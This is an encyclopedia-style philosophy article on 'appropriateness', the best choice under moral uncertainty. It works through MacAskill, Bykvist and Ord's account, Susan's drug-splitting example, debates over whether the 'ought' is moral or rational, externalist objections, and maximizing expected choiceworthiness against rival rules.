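# Appropriateness: what it is best to do under moral uncertainty

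## What "appropriate" means and how it differs from "right"

In moral philosophy, "appropriate" is a technical term for the best choice open to a person who does not know which moral theory is true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord gave the word this sense in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) and distinguished it from "right". An appropriate option can be wrong, and the person who chooses it sometimes knows this.

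Their main example concerns a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two patients about to die of the same condition. Anne is a human and Charlotte is a chimpanzee. If Susan gives Anne the whole vial, Anne survives with a disability, at half the welfare she would have in full health, and Charlotte dies. If Susan gives Charlotte the whole vial, Charlotte recovers completely and Anne dies. If Susan splits the drug, both survive at slightly less than half of full welfare. Susan is certain that welfare should be added up across individuals, but she is unsure whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. She thinks it equally likely that it counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. She has to act before she can learn more.

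| Susan's choice | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Total if chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Total if it counts fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, it is best to give Anne the whole vial, and splitting it is one unit worse. If chimpanzee welfare counts fully, it is best to give Charlotte the whole vial, and splitting it is two units worse. Splitting is therefore slightly wrong either way. Giving the whole vial to one patient is best on one view but fifty units short of the best act on the other, and so extremely wrong on that view. In the example, chimpanzee welfare does count fully, though Susan doesn't know this, so the right act is to give Charlotte the whole vial. It would still be reckless of Susan to do so, because for all she knows,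 she would be letting a woman die for no moral gain.

Susan faces moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one morally ought to do that would remain even if one knew all the relevant empirical facts. She knows exactly what the drug will do. Her credence, or degree of belief, in each of the two moral views is 0.5. Both views are first-order moral theories, which rank options without regard to anyone's doubts about which theory is true. The ranking is by choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. Some theories only order options from most to least choiceworthy, while others, including Susan's two, also specify how much more choiceworthy one option is than another.

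In the default usage of MacAskill and colleagues, an option is right, or permissible, when no available option is more choiceworthy, and otherwise it is wrong. This is a strict standard. A theory that let people fall a little short of the best would count splitting as permissible, so the example works only with theories that demand the maximum. (MacAskill and colleagues loosen the usage when they discuss supererogation, the doing of more than duty requires.)

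### The definition

MacAskill and colleagues call one option more appropriate than another if and only if a rational and morally conscientious agent, facing the same options with the same beliefs, would prefer it. An option is appropriate when no alternative is more appropriate. They intend the word to be neutral between people who think appropriateness is a moral matter and people who think it is a matter of rationality.

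A morally conscientious agent, in their sense, tries her best to find out what is right, prefers doing right to doing wrong, and cares more about serious wrongs than minor ones. The last trait matters in Susan's case. Someone who cared only whether her act was wrong, and not how wrong, would never split, because splitting is certain to be wrong, while treating Anne alone or Charlotte alone has an even chance of being right. An agent who cares more about grave wrongs has a reason to accept a certain minor wrong to avoid an even chance of a grave one.

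Because appropriateness is defined by a preference ordering, which can contain ties, more than one option may be appropriate. The ordering can also contain gaps, where the ideal agent neither prefers either of two options nor regards them as equally good. Those options are then incomparable in appropriateness. Whether an option is appropriate also depends on the person's beliefs and on the other options available. If Susan were nearly certain that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, treating Anne alone could become appropriate, although nothing about the patients or the drug had changed. If Susan could not split the drug, an appropriate choice would be a gamble with very high stakes.

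The definition refers to an ideal agent, so even a person who cares nothing for morality has appropriate and inappropriate options. This creates a small flaw, which MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge and set aside. An evil demon might arrange things so that an act does good only if a conscientious person performs it. The ideal agent would then prefer that act, even though it would do no good if the actual person, who isn't conscientious, performed it.

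They also leave open whether the credences that count are the ones a person has or the ones she would be justified in having. This makes no difference for Susan so long as her even split is reasonable. But it matters for a man who has talked himself into near certainty that the suffering of strangers is unimportant. He may act appropriately in ignoring their suffering if his actual credences count, but probably does not if the justified ones do.

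### Why one "ought" is not enough

Susan can conclude that she ought to split the drug while remaining just as unsure whether chimpanzee welfare counts, and her conclusion gives her no reason to change that. MacAskill and colleagues use this observation to argue that "ought" has two senses. Suppose it had only one. If chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, Susan ought to treat Anne, and if it counts fully, she ought to treat Charlotte. Either way, she ought not to split the drug. To believe in that same sense that she ought to split it, she would have to reject both theories, yet all her credence is in them. Her conclusion is consistent only if its "ought" has a different sense. They describe the difference as one of levels. First-order theories answer the first-level question of what to do, and the second-level question is what to do when one is unsure of that answer.

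A critic can reject the argument's assumption that Susan is correct to conclude that she ought to split, but a variation on the case makes this harder to defend. Suppose Susan knows that she will later reflect at length on the moral standing of animals, and that for $5 she can get a letter from her future self explaining her eventual view and the reasons for it. It seems obvious that she should buy the letter and read it before acting. But if only human welfare counts, it would be better to treat Anne and keep the $5, and if chimpanzee welfare counts fully, it would be better to treat Charlotte and keep the $5. (Susan will forget the whole episode afterwards, so the letter cannot improve her later decisions.) Anyone who recognizes only the first-level "ought" therefore has to regard buying the letter as a minor wrong.

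In a second case from MacAskill and colleagues, Jane is at dinner and can order either foie gras or a vegetarian risotto, which she would enjoy equally. The view she finds most plausible is that animal welfare has no moral value, so neither dish is morally better. She also finds some plausibility in the view that animal welfare does matter, which makes the risotto more choiceworthy. Because the risotto is better on one theory and worse on none, it dominates the foie gras, in the language of decision theory. MacAskill and colleagues think it very clear that Jane would act inappropriately in ordering the foie gras, whether or not eating it is wrong. Her order may therefore be right but inappropriate, the reverse of Susan's split, which is appropriate but certainly wrong. Jane's case is also less demanding than Susan's, because we can tell which dish she should order without comparing the size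 of a wrong on one theory with the size of a wrong on another.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson offers a rival example. Martha prefers steak to tofu. She has studied the ethics of eating meat and concluded that it is not wrong, though she is not certain. Weatherson has the intuition that she does nothing wrong in ordering the steak, and infers that taking a moral risk is not in itself wrong. Field's *Recklessness and Uncertainty* assigns Martha 20 units of pleasure from the steak and 5 from the tofu. She would therefore give up some pleasure by playing safe, whereas Jane would give up nothing, so a lenient judgment of Martha does not carry over to Jane.

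Some philosophers object to distinguishing several senses of "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, following Andrew Sepielli, calls those who accept several legitimate senses "dividers" and those who think there is only one, and argue about what it depends on, "debaters". Michael Zimmerman, a debater, imagines in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) a doctor, Jill, who has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best, Jill believes that B would be, and her evidence supports C. She asks a well-informed friend what she ought to do, and the friend replies that objectively she ought to give A, subjectively B, and prospectively (that is, on her evidence) C. This doesn't help Jill, who can give only one drug and wants to know which.

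Her complaint is fair against a friend who knows which drug is best but draws distinctions instead of naming it. It is weaker against the two "oughts" in Susan's case, because Susan has no way of acting on the first, and only the second-level "ought" identifies something for her to do. *Moral Decision Guides* (Smith 2022) describes a similar doctor who cannot know which act is objectively required, so the objective "ought" gives her only a prohibition on the safe option.

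### Three kinds of norm

Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, sorts norms by the kind of uncertainty that affects what they require. Objective norms, such as "do whatever will produce the most pleasure", do not depend on uncertainty. Descriptively subjective norms, such as "do whatever has the highest expected pleasure", depend only on a person's uncertainty about the facts. Expected pleasure is the average pleasure across the possible results, weighted by their probability. Normatively subjective norms depend on the person's uncertainty about morality as well as the facts. Appropriateness is a norm of this kind.

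A purely factual case, which MacAskill and colleagues adapt from Frank Jackson, shows how objective norms differ from descriptively subjective ones. Susan's patient Greg has either condition A or condition C, and she thinks them equally likely. Drug A cures condition A but kills someone with condition C, drug C does the reverse, and drug B almost completely cures either condition. Greg in fact has condition C. Susan objectively ought to give drug C, but a descriptively subjective norm, which takes account of her factual uncertainty, favors drug B. In the case of Anne and Charlotte, Susan has no factual doubts, so under both kinds of norm she ought to give everything to Charlotte, whose welfare does count. Only a normatively subjective norm, which takes account of her moral doubts, can favor splitting. Not all such norms do, since the rule of following whichever theory one finds most credible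 never favors the split.

Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman hold the middle position. As Field reports their view, it is wrong to gamble with a patient's life when the facts are in doubt, but a conscientious person does not respond to moral doubt by choosing the low-risk option. Podgorski argues against this position with an example. An honest angel who knows what is good brings Heloise a box and promises that something good will happen if she opens it. She hears a squeal from inside that only two creatures make, the azzip and the buzzip. Heloise divides her credence evenly between two theories of value. On Theory A, which is true, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On Theory B, the values are reversed.

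Clearly Heloise should open the box, since the angel has guaranteed a good result. But a norm that combines the true theory's values with only her factual uncertainty implies that she should leave it shut. She thinks the two creatures are equally likely, so opening the box has an expected value of half of +1 plus half of −2, or −0.5. This calculation omits that the box holds an azzip if Theory A is true and a buzzip if Theory B is. Norms that allow for moral uncertainty also fail if they treat her moral and factual uncertainty as unrelated. Podgorski argues that those norms are fairly easy to repair, but that the middle position has no comparable remedy.

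### Zimmerman's constraint

What is appropriate depends on what conscientiousness permits, because appropriateness is defined by what a conscientious agent would prefer. Zimmerman holds that conscientiousness "precludes deliberately doing what one believes to be overall morally wrong". The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2014 book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* describes this constraint as a filter, with the conscientious person striking out the options she believes are wrong. Susan believes that splitting the drug is wrong, so she must strike out this sensible option. She keeps the two reckless options, treating Anne alone and treating Charlotte alone, because each has an even chance of being right and she therefore doesn't believe that either is wrong. If the constraint holds and Susan's beliefs are as described, no conscientious agent would split the drug, so splitting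 it is not appropriate.

MacAskill and colleagues respond by weakening the constraint. In their version, a conscientious person never deliberately chooses an act she believes wrong over an act she believes right. The two versions are easy to confuse because someone who believes one option wrong usually believes another right. Susan cannot tell which of the other two options is right, so there is no option she believes right, and she can split the drug without violating the weaker version. Bykvist, one of the three authors, had already argued against Zimmerman in *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman’s Ignorance and Moral Obligation* (2018) that a conscientious agent can rationally choose an option that is guaranteed to be wrong.

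On the weaker version, a doctor could hand over the safe drug while thinking "I know this is wrong, but . . .", which the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds odd. Much of the oddity probably comes from using "wrong" so strictly that it covers a shortfall of one unit in fifty as well as a needless death. It would not be odd for the doctor to think that one of the other two options is slightly better and the other is terrible, but that there is no way to tell which is which.

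Someone who keeps the original constraint and still wants Susan to split the drug has to deny that splitting is wrong. Zimmerman does so by making obligation itself depend on evidence, including evidence about what is valuable. In the reviewer's example, Jill can give her patient a drug that partly relieves his condition, or she can prepare one of two complete cures. To make one cure she would have to kill a dog, and to make the other she would have to drive an ordinary kind of lichen to extinction. Her guru warns that one of the two cures would destroy something enormously valuable but won't say which. On Zimmerman's view, Jill ought to give the partial remedy, and she does nothing wrong by giving it. By the same reasoning, Susan is obliged to split the drug. Her two views about chimpanzees are treated as hypotheses about value, and neither alone determines her obligation. Zimmerman's "right"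 therefore plays the role that MacAskill and colleagues give to "appropriate".

This helps Susan only if she accepts it. The constraint concerns what a person believes to be wrong, and Susan may be convinced that her obligations depend on the true values, not on her evidence. She will then believe that splitting is wrong, even if Zimmerman is correct that it is not, and the constraint will forbid it. Zimmerman would have to show that no conscientious person could hold that conviction, or accept that a conscientious person who held it would not split.

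The reviewer also objects that if obligation depends on the evidence a person has taken in, new evidence changes her obligations and never reveals what they already were. Yet conscientious people reflect and seek advice partly to discover what they were obliged to do all along. When Susan pays $5 for the letter from her future self, she hopes to learn something about chimpanzees that was true before she opened it.

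## Is appropriateness a moral status or a rational one?

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong according to both of Susan's moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues hold that she ought to do it anyway, and they offer three interpretations of this "ought".

On the moral reading, the second-level "ought" is itself a moral one. Defenders of this reading cite the fact that we criticize people morally for taking needless moral risks. Suppose someone knows all the facts, thinks an act is very likely wrong, and does it anyway, although she knew another option carried no risk of wrongdoing. Our complaint seems to be about her morals, not just her reasoning.

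On the rational reading, a person ought to do what makes sense given her beliefs and preferences. This is the usual sense of "rational" in decision theory, and it applies whether or not the person's aims are moral. To draw conclusions about moral risk from it, MacAskill and colleagues suppose that the person is morally conscientious. For Jane, the risotto then dominates the foie gras by her own preferences, so it is the rational choice, and the argument uses no moral principle about risk.

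On the virtue reading, an act is appropriate if a rational person with the virtue of conscientiousness and the agent's moral credences would do it. The agent need not have the virtue. Kant's shopkeeper gives correct change only because honesty is good for business, but he does what an honest man would do and in that limited sense acts honestly. Similarly, a diner who cares nothing for animals and picks the risotto because it comes first on the menu does what a conscientious person would do.

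MacAskill and colleagues think it matters little which of these is correct, and they use "appropriate" as a "catch-all label" meant to be neutral between them.

### How neutral the label is

The readings agree about Susan and Jane because both women are conscientious. They disagree about Bill, a character in Harman's *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015). Bill is 90 percent sure that an act is obligatory, though omitting it would be only a minor wrong, and 10 percent sure that the act is gravely wrong. He doesn't care about morality at all. Harman points out that anyone who would advise a conscientious person in this position to be cautious should find the same argument just as compelling about Bill, even knowing that he won't be cautious. The advice is therefore moral, and not about how Bill can best pursue his goals.

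On the rational reading alone, Bill has no reason to be cautious, because caution serves none of his preferences. MacAskill and colleagues discuss two such objections. Weatherson (2014) argues in *Running Risks Morally* that a norm of rationality cannot explain what is morally bad about risking a serious wrong. Zimmerman objects that such a norm applies only to people who already have the right preferences. MacAskill and colleagues answer both objections with the virtue reading. Bill lacks a motive that a conscientious person would have, and if he takes the risk, he does what such a person would not do. Those are moral shortcomings even if his reasoning is faultless.

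One version of the rational reading, developed by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, leaves preferences out and requires only that a person's intentions cohere with her beliefs, including her moral ones. On this version, Bill would be irrational to run the risk, whatever he wanted. So Bill may be morally at fault, irrational, or neither, depending on the reading.

The definition of "more appropriate" is not neutral either. It refers to what a rational and morally conscientious agent would prefer, so it is very close to the virtue reading and excludes any rational reading based on people's actual preferences. Someone who favors the moral reading can accept the definition only as a test that usually identifies the appropriate options, not as an account of what makes them appropriate.

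MacAskill and colleagues treat the evil demon as an exception to their definition. Suppose the demon will save ten strangers if a conscientious person pays $100 to press a button, but will do nothing if anyone else presses it. The definition implies that a callous man ought to press it, although he would only waste his money. It fails because putting the ideal agent in his place changes what the button does. A second-level moral "ought" based on the man's own credences and the value of his own options would avoid this mistake, as would a definition based on what the ideal agent would want him to do. The exception does not affect ordinary decisions, but it suggests that the ideal agent's preferences are evidence of what is appropriate and do not make it appropriate.

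In their fourth chapter, MacAskill and colleagues stop being neutral on this question. They separate moral theories, which rank outcomes, from a theory of rationality, whose norms govern choice under both factual and moral uncertainty. They call these "norms of rationality". This separation affects which options are appropriate. Suppose a woman has some credence in a moral theory on which every gamble should be judged by its worst possible result. She can save ten people for certain, or take an even chance of saving thirty people or nobody. On that theory, she should save the ten. MacAskill and colleagues would take from the theory only the value of each outcome and then average, so the gamble counts as saving fifteen and beats the safe option. If caution about risk is a moral matter, they have overruled one of her moral views. They tentatively accept this result because they think such caution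 belongs to a theory of rationality, and their account does not cover uncertainty about rationality.

### The externalist objections

Externalists such as Weatherson and Harman deny that there is a special status of appropriateness to classify as moral or rational, because they think a person's factual doubts affect what she should do but her moral doubts usually don't. Weatherson holds that the most important norms for guiding and judging action are external to the agent, and Harman calls her version of externalism Actualism.

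Harman illustrates this with Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to some conservative speeches, Bob has 10 percent credence that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If he thinks teaching her would be wrong enough, a norm that accounts for moral risk will favor breaking the promise. Harman thinks Bob should teach Sue, and that Sue could reasonably resent a refusal even if she knew it came from moral caution.

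Harman does allow moral opinions to matter when they are evidence about the facts. For example, Betsy doesn't know what a button does. An adviser whose moral views she knows to be sound is 90 percent sure that pressing it is obligatory, though not very important, and 10 percent sure that it is gravely wrong. Betsy should not press the button, because the advice suggests that it might kill someone. Bob has no comparable doubt about what driving lessons do.

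Bob's case is awkward for MacAskill and colleagues. They could reply that the speeches don't justify anything like 10 percent credence, but that reply works only if justified credences are the ones that count. Harman has difficulty with Susan's case, because Actualism requires Susan to give Charlotte the whole vial, which seems reckless.

Weatherson's main argument against moral caution is that it requires an unpleasant motive, which the philosopher Michael Smith called moral fetishism. The fetishist cares about doing right as such, when she should care about what makes acts right, such as helping the needy or keeping promises. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares about both. Someone who cared only about rightness would be deficient, but so would someone who cared about people and promises but not at all about whether her acts were wrong. If she came to believe that an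 act was wrong, she would have no motive to start caring about whatever made it wrong.

They add that the two concerns favor the same act in a conscientious person. Suppose a doctor gives equal credence to two moral theories. On one, telling a patient a kind lie is a minor wrong, and on the other, telling him the painful truth is a major wrong. Her aversion to serious wrongs favors the lie. Together, her concerns for honesty and for the patient's suffering also favor it, if she cares about each as much as she thinks it matters.

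Weatherson concedes that it is not fetishistic to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might be free riding. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a large concession. A man who is sure that compassion is a virtue, but unsure whether machismo is a virtue or a vice, has a reason to choose the compassionate act over the macho one. If he acts on that reason, he is responding to moral uncertainty without thinking about rightness as such.

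Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, replies more generally that the quality of a person's motives does not settle whether her moral uncertainty affects what she should do. This reply is enough on the moral and rational readings, since an act can be appropriate even if choosing it for that reason would be priggish. The virtue reading also requires a defense of the motive itself, because if conscientiousness were a vice, doing what a conscientious person would do would not be a way of acting well.

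Huckleberry Finn is a test case for that defense, because he helps an enslaved friend to freedom out of compassion though he seems convinced that it is wrong. MacAskill and colleagues respond that they are judging only how well a person's preferences fit his moral beliefs, and that we can also judge whether he cares about what actually matters. Huck does badly by the first standard and well by the second. The response is reasonable, but it means that an appropriate act is not always the one we would most want someone to do.

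#### Blame

Harman's main argument is about blame. She assumes that people are blameworthy only if, given their state of mind, they should have acted differently. If moral beliefs help to determine what people should do, someone who is certain of a false moral view should act on it, and is blameless for doing so. One such person is Max, who works for a Mafia family and is sincerely convinced that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. But he knows that his victims are innocent, and Harman thinks this is enough to make him blameworthy.

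MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse. Susan is excused for doing something she knows to be slightly wrong because she has taken care. She considered all the available facts and moral arguments, still could not tell which act was right, and accepted a minor wrong to avoid risking a grave one. If she had formed her credences on blind faith, she would deserve no praise.

This reply separates Susan from a thoughtless Max, but Harman also describes a Max who has reflected on morality as much as most people do and has listened to the arguments against his view. He thinks his critics have fallen for a "wimpy" morality. Harman still blames him, because believing that such killings are obligatory already means caring too little about the victims. MacAskill and colleagues answer that someone who has done her best to find out what matters has done all we can expect. That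 is convincing for Susan, but it would also excuse Max for murder if he had really done his best.

In reply to Harman, Sepielli (2017) proposes in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting* that the excuse be narrowed to count only the credences a person ought to have. Harman had already considered this move. If people can justifiably adopt false moral views on the word of others, Max may have been justified in adopting his, and she would still blame him.

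The rational reading avoids the problem more cleanly, because it separates what a person should do from whether we may blame her. Geyer (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Culpability*, takes up Harman's argument and treats the norms for moral uncertainty as norms of rationality. Max can then be rational, given his beliefs and aims, and still be blameworthy for killing. The drawback is that the fact that splitting the drug is rational does not by itself excuse Susan, so her innocence needs a separate argument.

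Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, argues that moral ignorance differs from factual ignorance because moral facts, unlike some other facts, are accessible in principle. Moral ignorance is therefore arguably no excuse. But access in principle is little help to Susan, who must act before her patients die. Even Harman, an externalist, insists that ethics is hard and that many people who think carefully about it get it wrong.

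#### Uncertainty about one's own good

Weatherson also argues from self-interest. A man on his way home could stop at a gallery, where he knows the art is beautiful but that he won't enjoy it. He thinks it unlikely but possible that appreciating beauty is good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks the man makes no mistake by going straight home, and infers that there is no special "ought" for uncertainty about one's own good, and so none for moral uncertainty.

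MacAskill and colleagues object that visiting the gallery takes up the man's time, which counts against going. If he instead had two equally easy routes home, and one passed great architecture, he should take that one. They also describe Rebecca, who is evenly divided between thinking that a good life consists in pleasure and that it consists in self-realization. She can pursue only one of these, or she can have nearly the full amount of both by giving up one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. Clearly she should take the middle option. Her choice has the same structure as Susan's, but it isn't a moral one, which is some evidence that both women are following a norm of rationality.

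### Uncertainty about how to handle uncertainty

Susan might also doubt whether caution is the correct response to moral doubt. She would then need a further principle for handling that uncertainty, and she might doubt that principle too. Weatherson and Harman both raise this regress as an objection, and Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, counts higher-level uncertainty among the three most serious worries about the whole approach.

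MacAskill and colleagues reply that the threat of an infinite regress rests on a scope fallacy. Even if a person could be uncertain at any given level, it does not follow that she could be uncertain at every level at once, just as any runner might win a race though they cannot all win it together. They also doubt that people can be uncertain at every level, since it is hard even to say what uncertainty at the fourth level would be.

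They then sketch a rule for people whose uncertainty stops at some level. Let T1 be a first-order moral theory, T2 a theory of what to do when uncertain about T1, T3 a theory of what to do when uncertain about T2, and so on. A person should follow the first theory in this series about which she is not uncertain. For example, if she is uncertain about T1 but not T2, she should follow T2. A person who has never considered a theory counts as not uncertain about it.

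MacAskill and colleagues admit that the rule gives no answer to anyone who is uncertain at every level. They also admit a second flaw, which they credit Tarsney with noticing, that the rule never lets anyone act on a theory they are less than fully certain of. This is a serious problem because even if Susan is 99 percent confident in a particular T2, she has to set it aside and go to T3. If she has never thought about T3, she counts as not uncertain about it and has to follow a theory she has never heard of. MacAskill and colleagues leave the repair to others, though the rule would also stop them from acting on the parts of their own account that they hold only tentatively.

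Their more general defense is that every theory of choice applies to some people who doubt it. Even the principle "deal with moral uncertainty however you see fit" applies to someone who thinks it bad advice. John Broome calls this strict liability, and MacAskill and colleagues conclude that "we have to go externalist somewhere". Harman makes a similar point about belief with the example of Mary, who is convinced that a bad way of reasoning is a good one but still should not believe the conclusions it leads to.

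An externalist can then ask why strict liability should begin at the second level and not the first. This is easier to answer on the rational reading, because norms of rationality differ in kind from moral norms, and nobody can reason about her moral doubts without relying on some standard of good reasoning. On the moral reading, the second-level principles are just further moral principles, so it is harder to explain why Susan's doubts about chimpanzees should affect what she ought to do but her doubts about moral caution should not.

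### Whose aims matter

The philosopher Peter Graham defends a rational reading of a similar "ought" in cases of factual uncertainty. Smith examines his view using a version of Dr. Jill's case in which the only safe drug is a partial cure, as it is for Susan's patient Greg. Graham thinks moral obligation depends on the facts and not on Jill's evidence, so giving the partial cure is morally wrong. He agrees that Jill ought to give it, but calls this a pragmatic "ought", which follows by decision theory from her goals and probabilities and sounds moral only because her goals are moral. The devil uses the same "ought" when he concludes that he ought to cause a plague instead of an earthquake because a plague will cause more suffering.

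Smith objects that Jill ought to choose the partial cure even if she has no interest in being moral. Graham's later version answers this by supposing that she has the goals of a conscientious person, which he describes as the goals she ideally ought to have. Smith replies that there are many ideals, including perfect financial success and perfect athletic performance, and that picking the moral one makes the "ought" moral. Graham's later version closely resembles MacAskill and colleagues' definition of "more appropriate", so the objection applies to that definition too. Their ideal agent uses decision theory to choose but takes her aims from morality.

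Smith thinks principles for uncertain agents are part of morality. Prudence, law and etiquette may have principles of the same form, such as "do what is most likely to be best", but each gives its own kind of recommendation. A painter who wants the more beautiful of two colors does not apply his aesthetic standard by following a rule about which color makes financial sense. The shared form would explain why Rebecca's choice resembles Susan's without assuming that a single norm of rationality covers both. The argument is harder to extend to moral uncertainty, because Smith ties each principle to the moral theory the agent is trying to apply. Susan is torn between two theories, and neither includes a principle for deciding between them.

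Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, takes the rational reading in the opposite direction and removes the moral ideal. Decision theory normally begins with a person's own desires. MacAskill and colleagues use the rankings of moral theories instead, which Makins thinks suits only people whose preferences follow morality completely. Conscientiousness comes in degrees, and it isn't irrational to give self-interest some weight. Makins would therefore consider how much the person would desire each option on the supposition that a given theory is true, and then average these desires according to her credences. The expected desirability of an option A is

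ED(A) = d(A | T1) × P(T1) + d(A | T2) × P(T2) + . . .

where d(A | T1) is how much she would desire A supposing that T1 is true, and P(T1) is her credence in T1.

Makins describes a lottery winner who has 40 percent credence in an impartial theory and 60 percent in a theory that favors family. On the impartial theory, giving the money to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving it to relatives is worth 10. On the family theory, giving to the charity is worth 40 and giving to relatives is worth 60. Averaging the theories' own values gives 424 for the charity and 40 for the relatives. But suppose the winner loves his relatives. If the impartial theory were true, he would only slightly prefer the charity, by 50 to 40, and if the family theory were true, he would prefer his relatives by 70 to 10. The expected desirability is then 26 for the charity and 58 for the relatives, so it is rational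 for him to give the money to his relatives.

Makins accepts that a person who reasons in this way may be "morally criticisable", because the proposal concerns only whether his choices fit his beliefs and desires. Bill's desires would presumably be the same whichever moral theory he supposed to be true. If so, he could rationally ignore moral risk altogether.

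## How appropriateness relates to maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The definition of "appropriate" gives no method for working out what the ideal agent would prefer. MacAskill and colleagues' default method is to maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC). They hold that whenever we can calculate the expected choiceworthiness of the options, an option is appropriate if and only if no other option has higher expected choiceworthiness. MEC is a theory of which options are appropriate, not an account of what the word means, so people can reject it and still use the word in the same sense. Lloyd, for example, tentatively accepts their account of the word in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* but defends a different rule.

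### Three rival rules

An option's expected choiceworthiness is its average choiceworthiness across the theories a person has some credence in, with each theory weighted by that credence. For an option A,

EC(A) = P(T1) × CW1(A) + P(T2) × CW2(A) + . . .

where P(T1) is the person's credence in theory T1 and CW1(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to T1. Both of Susan's theories rank her choices by total welfare, so the totals can serve as choiceworthiness.

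| Susan's choice | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing (credence 0.5) | It counts fully (credence 0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Under MEC, then, Susan should split the drug, and this does not require her credences to be equal. If p is her credence that chimpanzee welfare counts fully, treating Anne alone has an expected choiceworthiness of 50, splitting has 49 + 49p, and treating Charlotte alone has 100p. Splitting beats treating Anne alone when p is above 1/49 and beats treating Charlotte alone when p is below 49/51, so it is the best choice when p is between about 2 and 96 percent.

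According to My Favorite Theory, an option is appropriate if and only if it is permissible on the theory the person finds most credible. According to its rival, My Favorite Option, an option is appropriate if and only if no other option is more likely to be permissible. Neither rule ever lets Susan split the drug, because splitting is certain to be slightly wrong. While she is evenly divided on whether chimpanzee welfare counts fully, both rules let her give the whole vial to either patient. If her credence that it does rose to 51 percent, both would require her to give the whole vial to Charlotte, despite a 49 percent chance that she was letting a woman die for nothing.

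Another problem with My Favorite Theory is that its results depend on how finely we divide theories. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit that people would share unequally and a slightly smaller one that they would share equally. She has 2 percent credence in utilitarianism, which favors the larger total. The other 98 percent is in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse-off and favors the equal division, but she splits it evenly among 98 versions that differ in how much extra weight they give. Utilitarianism is therefore her favorite theory, so under the rule she must choose the larger total, although she is 98 percent sure that this is wrong. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, would treat two theories as one only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which the theories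 differ. Tracy's versions differ in a few rare cases, so they would still count as separate theories.

My Favorite Option gives the sensible answer in Tracy's case, but it ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, show that it can also lead someone through a series of swaps to an option she is certain is worse than the one she started with. Ursula divides her credence almost evenly among three theories and starts with option A. Two of the theories rank B above A, so she swaps A for B. A different pair ranks C above B, and a third pair ranks A′ above C, so she swaps twice more. She ends up with A′, which all three theories rank below A.

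### The analogy with factual uncertainty

Susan's case suggests that stakes matter as well as credences, but MEC is only one way of combining them. The argument for MEC in particular is that we should treat moral uncertainty as we treat factual uncertainty. The standard approach to factual uncertainty is expected utility theory, on which we should maximize the probability-weighted average of value. So, by analogy, we should maximize expected choiceworthiness under moral uncertainty.

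In support of the first premise, MacAskill and colleagues point out that we don't use a different decision theory for each subject we are uncertain about, such as biology, so it would be arbitrary to make an exception for morality. Rosenqvist (2024), in a review of their book *Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of some former neighbors who wanted to kill the rats in their street but would have thought it wrong to put down poison that had a small chance of killing a child. Rosenqvist suggests that an act with a 0.1 percent risk of killing a creature with moral standing is just as problematic as killing a creature that has a 0.1 percent chance of having moral standing.

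People sometimes can't tell whether their uncertainty is factual or moral. Sophie is certain that she ought not to eat any animal that is a person, but she is unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. If factual and moral uncertainty called for different rules, it could be worth her while to devote a lot of resources to finding out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which MacAskill and colleagues find bizarre.

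One objection is that moral truths are necessary. Utilitarianism is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so it doesn't have a chance of being true in the way a coin has a chance of landing heads. MacAskill and colleagues reply with an example from mathematics. Suppose someone offers you a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. The bet is either necessarily worth $1 or necessarily worth nothing. Yet if you haven't worked out the digit, your credence that it is a 7 should be 0.1, and 10 cents is a sensible price for the bet. They admit that this departs from standard probability theory, which assigns every necessary truth a probability of 1, and they leave that problem for another time. But anyone who is uncertain about mathematics faces the same problem, whatever they think about morality.

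Sepielli agrees that people can be more or less confident of moral claims, but thinks a rule for action needs probabilities that do not depend on how confident anyone is. It is hard to say what would determine these probabilities. When we give a coin an even chance of landing heads, we set aside facts we can't access, but all basic moral truths can seem equally accessible to reflection.

Even if the analogy holds, it establishes MEC only if expected utility theory is correct for factual uncertainty. MacAskill and Ord accept this. Their main claim is that moral and factual uncertainty should be treated the same way, whatever the right treatment is.

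### From the definition to the rule

We can also try to derive MEC from the definition of appropriateness. Suppose a woman has equal credence in two theories. On T1, option A is right and option B is a minor wrong. On T2, A is a major wrong and B is right. A conscientious agent would prefer B, however much worse the major wrong is. But if the woman's credence in T1 is 80 percent, this reasoning no longer gives an answer. MEC favors B only if the major wrong is more than four times as bad as the minor one, and the definition doesn't set so exact a threshold. At this point in their argument, MacAskill and colleagues decline to say how the agent should make the trade-off.

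To get MEC, we have to add three assumptions, any of which a critic can deny: that the strength of a conscientious agent's preferences matches differences in choiceworthiness, that these differences are comparable across theories, and that a rational agent maximizes expected utility.

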